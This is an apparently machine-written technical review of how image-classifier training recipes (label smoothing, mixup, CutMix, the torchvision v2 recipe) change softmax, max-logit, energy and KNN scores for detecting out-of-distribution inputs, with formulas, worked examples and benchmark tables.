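# How Training Choices Affect Softmax-Based Detection of Unfamiliar Inputs

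## Softmax scores and how detection of unfamiliar inputs is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input differs from a model's training data. A classifier with ten animal categories assigns one of them to any picture, even one of a lorry, because it has no other option. An OOD detector decides for each input whether to accept the classifier's answer or flag the input for a person or a fallback system. Inputs from the same source and classes as the training data are in-distribution (ID). In most research on image classifiers, OOD inputs are pictures of things that belong to none of the training classes.

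The detectors that need the least extra computation reuse numbers the classifier already produces. An input may be unfamiliar if the classifier spreads its probability over many classes or gives low raw scores. Scores like these are called post-hoc, and engineers can compute them from a finished model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) lists avoiding retraining among their advantages. The quality of the signal still depends on how the model was trained. Label smoothing, heavier data augmentation, new loss functions and longer training schedules all came into common use mainly to raise accuracy, and a change that raises accuracy can make the detection signal worse.

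### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

Nearly every classifier in this literature ends the same way. The body of the network converts an input $x$ into a vector of numbers $f$, its features. A final linear layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix and adds an offset, $v = Wf + b$, which gives one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

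$$p_j = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{v_i}}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Adding 3 to all three logits would leave those probabilities exactly where they are, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

Standard training uses one-hot labels, vectors with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The cross-entropy loss compares the label with the softmax output, and for a one-hot label it reduces to $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to logit $j$ is $p_j$ minus the label's $j$th entry. In the example above, with the first class correct, the gradients are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017, so gradient descent raises the first logit and lowers the other two. The gradients shrink as the prediction improves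 but never reach zero. Doubling the logits to 10, 4 and 2 cuts the loss from 0.066 to 0.003 without changing the predicted class, so one-hot training still favors larger gaps between logits after the classifier gets the image right.

This loss does not include unfamiliar inputs, so their scores are a by-product of training. *Position*, a position paper on OOD detection, argues from this that there is no reason to expect a classifier trained only on ID classes to identify OOD inputs; for example, a cat–dog classifier may label an airplane with high confidence.

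### The maximum softmax probability

The by-product turns out to be useful anyway. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the probability of the predicted class, now usually called the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_j p_j$$

They found that correct predictions tend to get a higher MSP than wrong predictions or OOD inputs do. They measured the separation with AUROC, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC reached 95% when the OOD inputs were photographs of scenes.

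Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax probabilities are misleading individually but useful for ranking familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but real digits mostly scored higher, so the AUROC was 90%. Detection was weaker on text close to the training data. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics separated them from five held-out topics with an AUROC of 75%, and a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text separated it from weblogs with an AUROC of only 61%.

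Failure prediction, which separates correct from incorrect predictions on ID inputs, is a different task from OOD detection, although both can use the MSP as a score. Calibration is also distinct from OOD detection, since the expected calibration error compares a model's confidence with its accuracy on ID data only.

### Scores that skip the softmax

One weakness of the MSP shows up when a classifier has many similar classes. A clear photograph of a dog may split its probability between two breeds, and the MSP drops although nothing about the picture is unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit instead, the max-logit score (MLS):

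$$S_{\text{MLS}}(x) = \max_j v_j$$

If the dog gets logits of 10, 10 and 0 and some unfamiliar object gets 4, 0 and 0, the MSP is about 0.50 for the dog and 0.96 for the object, so it wrongly rates the object as more familiar. The max-logit scores are 10 and 4, which is the correct order. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, the max logit's advantage over the MSP grew with the scale of the problem. The two scores were nearly equal on CIFAR-10 (90.08% against 90.22% average AUROC), but for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene the max logit raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. For an ImageNet classifier, the max logit did better than the MSP against texture photographs, 87% to 80%, but worse against one kind of synthetic noise, 79% to 89%.

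The energy score pools all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{v_j}$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced it with the opposite sign, as an energy that is low for familiar inputs; the formula here is their negative energy, so that high means familiar for every score. It is a smooth version of the largest logit, and can exceed it by at most $\log C$, about 2.3 for ten classes. Liu and colleagues also derived an identity that ties the scores together:

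$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{MLS}} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be high for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave an ID image and a photograph of a house number nearly equal MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

The k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) score does not use the logits at all. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each feature vector to length one, $z = f / \lVert f \rVert_2$, and measure the distance from a new input to the $k$-th closest training example:

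$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. They found that without the scaling, distances between the features of a standard classifier work poorly. Because the KNN score is computed from the layer just before the logits, comparing it with the max-logit score helps to show where in the network a training change harms detection.

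### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

Any of these scores becomes a detector once somebody picks a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{accept if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \qquad \text{flag if } S(x) < \lambda$$

Practitioners usually set $\lambda$ to accept 95% of ID inputs, using ID data alone, so they don't have to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly drawn ID input scores above a randomly drawn OOD input, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives the formula with half credit for ties.

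For example, suppose three ID inputs have scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and three OOD inputs have scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. The ID inputs at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all three OOD inputs. The ID input at 0.70 scores higher than the OOD inputs at 0.60 and 0.50 but lower than the one at 0.80. The ID input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 88.9%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. With three ID inputs, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.70. The detector then accepts one of the three OOD inputs, the one scoring 0.80, so the FPR95 is 33%.

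FPR95 and AUROC can give conflicting results. Liu and colleagues compared the energy score with the MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Averaged over six OOD sets, the energy score lowered FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On texture photographs, it improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8%, while AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would deploy, and does not reflect how far apart two scores are. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) proposes a measure of how quickly errors increase as the threshold moves, and one model with an AUROC above 95% scored worst on it.

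FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive, and papers differ on this. Liu and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat ID inputs as positive. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, treats anomalies as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. AUROC is the same under both conventions, because negating every score and swapping the classes does not change whether each pair is ranked correctly.

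### When a change in scores matters

Lowering all six scores in the example by 0.10 gives ID scores of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60 and OOD scores of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The AUROC is still eight ninths because every pair keeps its order. The threshold that accepts all ID inputs drops to 0.60 and still accepts one OOD input. If only the ID scores are lowered, by 0.25, they become 0.70, 0.65 and 0.45, while the OOD scores stay at 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. Only four of the nine pairs are then in the correct order, so the AUROC falls to 44%, which is worse than guessing.

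Xiong, Xu and Yao, in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, make the same observation about max-logit scores. They add a proposition that, if ID scores are not negative, AUROC falls when training shrinks ID scores by a larger fraction than OOD scores, and falls further as the gap between the two fractions grows. For example, an ID input that scores 12 ranks correctly above an OOD input that scores 9, but if the ID score falls by 30% and the OOD score by 5%, they become 8.4 and 8.55, and the order reverses. Detection depends on how ID and OOD scores change relative to each other, so a training recipe does not necessarily harm it by making a network's logits smaller or its probabilities less confident.

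A uniform drop in scores does cause a problem for anyone who keeps the old threshold. With $\lambda$ left at 0.70 after the drop of 0.10, the detector flags one of the three ID inputs and still accepts the OOD input whose score is now exactly 0.70. Resetting the threshold using new ID scores fixes this.

### The benchmarks

Most recent results on images come from one test suite, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which uses four ID datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less compute to train on.

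Each comes with near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD sets, which plainly differ. In the suite's predecessor, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the ID data in what they depict, and far-OOD images also differ visibly in style or domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which both contain pictures of objects, and the far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how hard they were to detect instead of by meaning. The near group is SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far group is iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Lower AUROC on ImageNet's near-OOD sets is therefore partly a result of how the sets were sorted.

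With plain cross-entropy training, the four scores gave these AUROCs, near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it, each averaged over the sets in its group:

| ID dataset | MSP | Max-logit | Energy | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 87.5 / 91.1 | 87.6 / 91.2 | 90.6 / 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 80.2 / 82.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 81.6 / 93.2 |
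| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 / 85.2 | 76.5 / 89.6 | 75.9 / 89.5 | 71.1 / 90.2 |

No score is best on every benchmark. KNN leads on CIFAR-10 but comes last on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD sets. Max-logit and energy are never more than about 0.6 points apart, as their formulas would suggest. The MSP is competitive on near-OOD sets but falls more than four points behind on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD sets. Far-OOD sets are not always easier than near-OOD sets, since three of the four scores do worse on the far sets for CIFAR-100.

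Small differences in detection results call for caution because results vary between training runs. For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, three times for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The far-OOD result for energy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.92 points across those runs. Xiong and colleagues repeated the max-logit baselines on these datasets, and their results, in the supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, were within about a point of the originals.

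For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues did no repeat runs. They scored one ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, using pretrained weights from the public library torchvision. The results in the bottom row of the table therefore come from a single set of weights and the training recipe that torchvision's maintainers used.

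## A newer training recipe that raised accuracy and weakened detection

The torchvision library offers two sets of ImageNet-1K weights for ResNet-50. The v1 weights, which produced the ImageNet-1K results above, were trained for 90 epochs with random cropping and horizontal flipping as the only augmentations. The v2 weights, released in 2021, were trained with more techniques and are almost five points more accurate. Xiong and colleagues noticed that almost all the leading OOD detection methods still relied on v1 weights. When they ran the same tests on v2 weights, detection got much worse.

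Earlier studies had mostly found that more accurate classifiers also detect unfamiliar inputs better, and Zhang and colleagues had reported that data augmentation helps detection. The v2 networks are more accurate and are trained with more augmentation, so there was reason to expect better detection from them.

### What the v2 recipe adds

PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021), a blog post introducing the recipe, breaks the improvement for ResNet-50 into steps, each added on top of the ones before it:

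| Step | What changes | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Larger batches, a warm-up period and a smooth (cosine) decay replace sudden drops | 0.36 |
| TrivialAugment | Each image gets one random transformation, such as a brightness change, at a random strength | 0.31 |
| Longer training | 600 epochs instead of 90 | 1.80 |
| Random erasing | A patch of the image goes blank, with probability 0.1 | 0.19 |
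| Label smoothing | A tenth of the label's weight moves from the correct class to all classes equally | 0.32 |
| Mixup | Two images, and their labels, blend together | 0.12 |
| CutMix | A patch of one image replaces part of another, and the labels blend | 0.28 |
| Weight decay | A smaller penalty on large weights, and none for normalisation layers | 0.53 |
| Smaller training crops | 176 pixels instead of 224 | 0.16 |
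| Weight averaging | The final weights are a running average over training (an exponential moving average, or EMA) | 0.25 |
| Test-image resizing | 232 pixels instead of 256 before the final crop | 0.22 |
| Repeated augmentation | Training uses four differently augmented copies of an image | 0.18 |

Label smoothing, mixup and CutMix are the only steps that change the training labels. With 1,000 classes, label smoothing gives the correct class a target of 0.9001 instead of 1 and every other class 0.0001. If mixup blends 70% of a cat photo with 30% of a dog photo, the target becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The recipe applies either mixup or CutMix, chosen at random.

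The three label-changing steps together add 0.71 of the 4.73 points, but removing them might not lower accuracy by exactly that amount. PyTorch calls the step-by-step breakdown an oversimplification and warns that it overstates the gain from longer training (1.80 points), because extra epochs help mainly in combination with the new learning-rate schedule and strong augmentation.

### The v1 and v2 networks compared

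ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-1K rises from 76.18% with v1 weights to 80.92% with v2, but its max-logit AUROC, averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD groups, falls from 83.02% to 72.84%. Xiong and colleagues describe this as a 4% improvement in accuracy and a 12% decrease in AUROC. The 4% appears to be in percentage points (the gain is 4.7 points), while the 12% appears to be relative to the starting AUROC (the drop is 10.2 points).

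The loss looks even larger in FPR95, which rises from 38.2% to 83.5% on the far-OOD sets. At the higher rate, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts about five in six plainly unfamiliar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* independently confirms the direction. Averaged over 21 scores and eight OOD sets, its results give an AUROC of 74.3% for the v2 network and 89.1% for a baseline ResNet-50.

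Xiong and colleagues tested five convolutional networks for which torchvision has both versions. The AUROCs here are for the max-logit score, with v1 before the arrow and v2 after it:

| Network | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.18 → 80.92 | 76.46 → 69.20 | 89.58 → 76.47 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.64 → 81.22 | 78.49 → 72.06 | 89.37 → 79.28 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.50 → 81.64 | 78.69 → 66.56 | 89.02 → 68.32 |
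| RegNet | 80.44 → 82.96 | 78.58 → 72.13 | 88.13 → 78.41 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.91 → 72.22 | 72.01 → 73.89 | 88.68 → 80.74 |

All five networks gain accuracy but lose far-OOD AUROC, and none loses as many points on the near-OOD sets. Wide ResNet-50 loses more than 20 points on far-OOD inputs and ends up detecting them barely better than near-OOD inputs. MobileNetV2 is the least affected. Its accuracy rises by only 0.3 points, and its near-OOD AUROC improves by about two.

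The evidence for transformers, a different family of networks, is more limited. Xiong and colleagues write that similar trends hold for Swin-T and ViT, but they report results only for the v2 weights of each. Swin-T reaches 81.59% accuracy with max-logit AUROCs of 75.66% (near) and 84.80% (far), and ViT-B/16 reaches 81.14% with 68.30% and 83.54%. Both are worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the v1 ResNet-50, despite being about five points more accurate. Architecture and recipe both differ in that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the recipe.

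### How much each score loses

The fall of ten points for ResNet-50 applies only to the max-logit score. Other scores computed from the same two sets of weights lose anywhere from less than one point to almost 30. Each AUROC below is the average of the near-OOD and far-OOD results:

| Score | v1 | v2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.63 | 77.01 | −3.62 |
| Max-logit | 83.02 | 72.84 | −10.18 |
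| Energy | 82.68 | 52.88 | −29.80 |
| GEN | 83.31 | 82.46 | −0.85 |
| KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | −0.73 |
| ViM | 82.38 | 57.01 | −25.37 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 | 65.77 | −20.91 |

GEN is a form of entropy computed from the largest softmax probabilities. ViM and NNGuide combine the energy score with measurements taken from the features.

The energy score's collapse is surprising because energy and max-logit were almost interchangeable on v1 weights. Xiong and colleagues do not analyse the difference, but an identity derived by Liu and colleagues suggests a cause. The energy score equals the largest logit plus a term, $-\log S_{\text{MSP}}$, that grows as the MSP falls. This term is 0.51 for an input with an MSP of 0.6 and 2.30 for one with an MSP of 0.1. Suppose an ID input has the higher MSP and a max logit of 20, and an OOD input has the lower MSP and a max logit of 14. Their energy scores are 20.5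 and 16.3, which correctly ranks the ID input as more familiar. If training compresses the max logits to 8 and 7 and the MSPs stay the same, the energy scores become 8.5 and 9.3, and the OOD input is ranked as more familiar. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that the v2 recipe does narrow the distribution of max logits and makes ID and OOD inputs overlap more.

NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a similarity to nearby training examples, so it has the same problem. On RegNet, its AUROC drops from 87.09% with v1 weights to 42.82% with v2 weights, which is worse than guessing. An engineer who picked NNGuide because it was the best of these seven scores on v1 weights, and later upgraded to v2 for accuracy, would have a detector that ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones more often than not.

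GEN uses only the network's outputs, yet it loses less than a point on ResNet-50, 0.9 points on RegNet and 1.6 on MobileNetV2. The v2 networks' softmax probabilities therefore still contain most of what a detector needs. v2 training mainly harms scores that use the absolute size of the logits, whereas the MSP and GEN depend only on the differences between them.

The newer recipe also changes which simple score is best. On ResNet-50 with the v1 weights, the max logit beats the MSP by 2.4 points. On the v2 weights for ResNet-50, Swin-T and ViT-B/16, the MSP beats the max logit, which beats the energy score. The max logit's advantage on large problems, which Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2019, therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

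### Testing one ingredient at a time

Torchvision's v2 weights were trained with all the changes at once, so comparing them with v1 can't identify which ones weaken detection. To find out, Xiong and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200, following the benchmark's standard setup of 100 epochs with a cosine learning-rate schedule. Most networks added one ingredient to the v1 recipe, and a few added a combination. The researchers trained every configuration with three random seeds and reported the means.

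The paper divides the ingredients into label-based augmentations (label smoothing, mixup and CutMix), data-based augmentations that change only the image (random erasing and TrivialAugment), and training techniques (longer training, adjusted weight decay and weight averaging). In the main text, "mixup" means mixup and CutMix together, but the supplement also includes separate tests of each. Longer training means 200 epochs, and the weight-decay adjustment removes the penalty from the normalisation layers.

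The first column of numbers is accuracy. In the others, AUROC stands before the slash and FPR95 after it:

| Recipe | Accuracy | Max-logit, near-OOD | Max-logit, far-OOD | KNN, near-OOD | KNN, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 86.37 | 82.90 / 59.76 | 91.11 / 34.03 | 81.59 / 58.26 | 91.49 / 31.15 |
| + label smoothing | 86.87 | 80.74 / 67.81 | 87.25 / 47.82 | 81.37 / 58.46 | 91.14 / 31.49 |
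| + mixup only | 87.11 | 82.47 / 62.21 | 90.49 / 35.81 | 81.39 / 59.31 | 90.84 / 32.55 |
| + CutMix only | 86.30 | 78.65 / 73.57 | 86.25 / 54.45 | 80.49 / 60.82 | 89.81 / 36.24 |
| + mixup and CutMix | 86.86 | 81.48 / 65.49 | 88.70 / 43.87 | 80.98 / 60.31 | 90.17 / 35.26 |
| + random erasing | 86.54 | 82.57 / 60.40 | 90.94 / 34.52 | 81.24 / 58.45 | 90.31 / 34.35 |
| + TrivialAugment | 87.04 | 82.43 / 59.81 | 91.15 / 33.04 | 81.06 / 59.36 | 90.43 / 33.56 |
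| + label smoothing, mixup and CutMix | 86.92 | 79.85 / 71.43 | 86.75 / 51.04 | 81.03 / 59.88 | 90.29 / 34.21 |
| + all five augmentations | 86.85 | 79.18 / 72.55 | 86.50 / 52.88 | 81.24 / 58.49 | 89.70 / 36.64 |
| + adjusted weight decay | 86.37 | 82.60 / 59.98 | 91.82 / 30.93 | 80.22 / 62.58 | 91.09 / 33.78 |
| + weight averaging | 86.40 | 82.74 / 59.12 | 92.83 / 27.71 | 80.53 / 61.56 | 92.21 / 29.20 |
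| + longer training | 87.01 | 83.00 / 59.94 | 91.04 / 33.74 | 81.78 / 58.08 | 91.28 / 31.63 |
| v2 (200 epochs) | 88.08 | 78.11 / 77.39 | 85.80 / 61.35 | 82.32 / 57.04 | 90.92 / 33.59 |

Label smoothing lowers the max-logit AUROC by 3.0 points on average, and mixup and CutMix together lower it by 1.9. Most of the pair's drop comes from CutMix, which by itself lowers AUROC by 4.6 points without raising accuracy. Mixup at the recipe's mild setting lowers it by only 0.5. All five augmentations together lower it by 4.2 points, most of the 5.1 lost with the full v2 recipe.

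Random erasing and TrivialAugment barely change the max-logit result. Each averages about 0.2 points below the v1 row, but that row comes from the benchmark's published checkpoints. Xiong and colleagues' own v1 runs averaged 86.64%, slightly below both. TrivialAugment still adds 0.7 points of accuracy, as much as any single ingredient except mixup, so an accuracy gain need not come with worse detection. Among the training techniques, weight averaging stands out slightly, with a far-OOD AUROC 1.7 points above v1's. The table doesn't show how much the three runs varied, so differences of less than about a point are best treated as no change.

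Xiong and colleagues trace the difference to the size of the logits. Label smoothing and mixing reduce the largest logit by a greater fraction on ID inputs than on OOD inputs, while random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly affect it.

The KNN score changes much less. Label smoothing lowers it by 0.3 points on average and CutMix by 1.4, and the full v2 recipe leaves it almost unchanged (86.5% for v1, 86.6% for v2). Since KNN uses the features and not the logits, Xiong and colleagues conclude that most of the damage is in the logits and only a little is in the features. The inference is reasonable, but the usual KNN score ignores the length of the feature vectors, which affects the logits, so it could miss damage there.

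Some rows elsewhere in the paper are mislabeled. The main paper and the supplement each compare ways to fix mixup on ImageNet-200 and list an average AUROC of 84.00% for "v1+mixup". The ablation table, a test of different smoothing strengths, and a comparison across scores all list that number under label smoothing instead. The correct figure for mixup with CutMix is 85.09%. For CIFAR-10, one supplementary table swaps the label-smoothing and mixup rows relative to two others that agree with each other. The numbers here are the ones that match across tables, and they make mixing look less harmful on ImageNet-200 than the main paper's comparison does.

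Whether label smoothing or mixing does more harm also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowers max-logit AUROC by about 5 points and mixing by less than 3. On CIFAR-100, mixing lowers it by about 5 points and label smoothing by about 1. The complete v2 recipe leaves AUROC on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, partly because TrivialAugment helps a great deal there, but near-OOD FPR95 still worsens from 61.3% to 72.2%.

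Adding training changes one at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination, and longer training may be an example. Doubling training from 100 to 200 epochs leaves the v1 recipe's average max-logit AUROC unchanged at 87.0%. With the v2 recipe, it raises accuracy from 86.74% to 88.08% but lowers AUROC from 82.8% to 82.0% and raises far-OOD FPR95 from 52.1% to 61.4%. Torchvision's ResNet-50 trained for 600 epochs and lost twice as many AUROC points on ImageNet-1K as the ResNet-18 did on ImageNet-200. The ablation does not show whether the extra epochs, the larger network or the thousand classes caused the larger loss. It also leaves out the smaller crops and repeated augmentation, and its v1 baseline already uses the cosine schedule, so the effect of those three changes on detection remains unknown.

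## Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes only the training target, so its effect on the logits is easier to work out on paper than that of the other v2 ingredients. If $y_j$ is the one-hot label's entry for class $j$ and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the label's weight that smoothing spreads over all $C$ classes, the new target is

$$y^{\text{LS}}_j = (1-\alpha)\,y_j + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

The v2 recipe uses $\alpha = 0.1$, as do most of the experiments below. With ten classes, this gives the correct class a target of 0.91 and each of the others a target of 0.01.

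### A finite gap between logits

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss keeps its earlier form, with the smoothed target in place of the one-hot label:

$$\frac{\partial L^{\text{LS}}}{\partial v_j} = p_j - y^{\text{LS}}_j$$

It reaches zero when the softmax probabilities equal the target. One-hot labels put that point out of reach, because no finite logits make softmax output exactly 1. Smoothed labels bring it within reach. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is $e$ raised to the difference between their logits, so at the minimum of the loss the correct logit exceeds every other logit by

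$$\ln\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/C}{\alpha/C} = \ln\left(1+\frac{C(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$ this gap is about 4.5 for 10 classes, 7.5 for 200 and 9.1 for 1,000. The gap grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the one-hot case. Networks trained on one-hot labels still have finite logits, but only because weight decay limits their size and training stops.

Doubling the logits of 5, 2 and 1 from the earlier example cuts the one-hot loss, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ it raises the smoothed loss from 0.30 to 0.47. With three classes, the smoothed loss is lowest when the top logit exceeds each of the others by 3.3, and doubling widens these gaps from 3 and 4 to 6 and 8.

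The formula fixes only the differences between logits, and adding the same number to all of them would change the max-logit score but not the loss. In practice, the logits average close to zero. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) measured a mean logit of about 0.003 for a ResNet-50 they trained on ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.2$. If the logits average zero and the incorrect ones are all equal, the largest logit at the minimum is $1 - 1/C$ times the gap, or about 4.1 for 10 classes and 9.1 for 1,000. Smoothing therefore gives the max-logit score a finite target too. In *Adaptive Label Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2024) plotted the scores of CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that, with smoothing, the average MSP settled near $1-\alpha$ and the max logits became much smaller.

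### The push on the top logit

Subtracting the one-hot gradient from the smoothed one leaves the part that smoothing adds, which is $\alpha(y_j - 1/C)$ for class $j$. For the network's top logit, the value depends on whether the prediction is right:

$$\text{right: } \alpha\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -\frac{\alpha}{C}$$

Compared with one-hot training, label smoothing pushes the top logit down when the prediction is right and slightly up when it is wrong. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the pushes are 0.09 down and 0.01 up. With 1,000 classes, they are 0.0999 down and 0.0001 up, so smoothing barely changes the push on the top logit when the prediction is wrong.

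Xia and colleagues used this difference to explain why smoothing harms failure prediction, which they call selective classification. When they average over the labels an image might have, the downward push becomes $\alpha(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \alpha/C$, where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong. If two images have the same MSP but the network is right with probability 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes the pushes are 0.0899 and 0.0499. The more reliable prediction loses more confidence, so MSP gets worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

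Their experiments fit this account. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet without mixup or CutMix, varying only $\alpha$. Smoothing lowered the error rate slightly. But when they set a threshold to allow only 1% errors among accepted predictions, every smoothed model had to reject nearly all of its inputs. Among predictions with the same MSP, wrong ones had higher max logits than right ones in the smoothed ResNet-50, but about the same max logits in the one trained on one-hot labels. Similarly, recurrent networks that classified film reviews made fewer errors with heavy smoothing ($\alpha = 0.6$) but were worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

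None of this is a test of OOD detection. Every test input in these experiments belonged to one of the training classes, and Xia and colleagues leave the effect of smoothing on OOD detection to future work. One of their experiments comes close to it, though. They mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of images with the highest MSP:

| ResNet-50 training | Sketches accepted | Wrong predictions among them |
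|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1,148 | 74 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1,666 | 296 |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 2,280 | 549 |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 2,362 | 647 |

Accepting a sketch of a dog isn't an error in itself, because the sketch still shows a dog. But the network wasn't trained on sketches, and heavier smoothing put more of them among its most confident predictions. The same happened with the transformer, where accepted sketches rose from 559 to 1,470.

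### From smaller logits to worse detection

Xiong and colleagues apply a similar argument to OOD detection. They prove two propositions about max logits, one about gradients and one about rankings.

The gradient proposition compares a single step of gradient descent with and without smoothing, starting from the same weights. If $\Delta v_{\max}$ is the change in the top logit, then

$$\Delta v_{\max} - \Delta v^{\text{LS}}_{\max} \;\propto\; \frac{\partial L^{\text{LS}}}{\partial v_{\max}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{\max}} \;\ge\; 0$$

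so the top logit grows less with smoothing. To prove it, Xiong and colleagues approximate the change in the top logit as a negative multiple of its gradient, and then evaluate the difference between the two gradients as $\alpha(1 - 1/C)$.

That value is correct only if the top logit belongs to the correct class. The proposition does not include this condition, and for a misclassified image the difference is $-\alpha/C$, so the inequality reverses. The error is easy to repair. If the network classifies a share $a$ of its training images correctly, the average downward push is

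$$a\,\alpha\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right) - (1-a)\,\frac{\alpha}{C} = \alpha\left(a-\frac{1}{C}\right)$$

which is positive whenever the network does better than chance. The proposition is false for some individual images but true on average for any classifier worth using.

The approximation in the proof is a bigger weakness. It ignores the gradients on the other logits because the top logit's gradient is supposed to be much larger. For a correct prediction, the top gradient is as large as all the others combined, so it is much larger than each of them only when the remaining probability is spread over many classes. In the earlier example with logits of 5, 2 and 1, the second logit's gradient is almost three-quarters the size of the top one's. A single step is also a poor guide to a full training run, in which the two networks diverge. The finite gap at the minimum of the loss is better evidence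 that smoothing shrinks the top logit, and it doesn't depend on the approximation.

The ranking proposition covers the case from the first section in which ID scores shrink by a larger fraction ($r_i$) than OOD scores ($r_o$), so AUROC falls. If an ID max logit of 10 shrinks by 40% and an OOD max logit of 8 shrinks by 20%, they become 6 and 6.4, and the OOD input now ranks higher. An OOD max logit of 7 would shrink to 5.6 and still rank below the ID input. In general, a correctly ordered pair flips when the OOD score is more than $(1-r_i)/(1-r_o)$ times the ID score. That ratio is 0.75 here, so AUROC falls by the share of pairs in which the OOD score is between 75% and 100% of the ID score.

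Xiong and colleagues plotted the max logits of the ImageNet-200 training and test images to check the condition that ID max logits are not negative, and found none below zero. The proof also assumes that all ID inputs shrink by one fraction and all OOD inputs by another. An extension lets the fractions vary by input but requires every ID input to shrink by a larger fraction than any OOD input. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition, so the proposition is best read as describing a typical pair of ID and OOD inputs.

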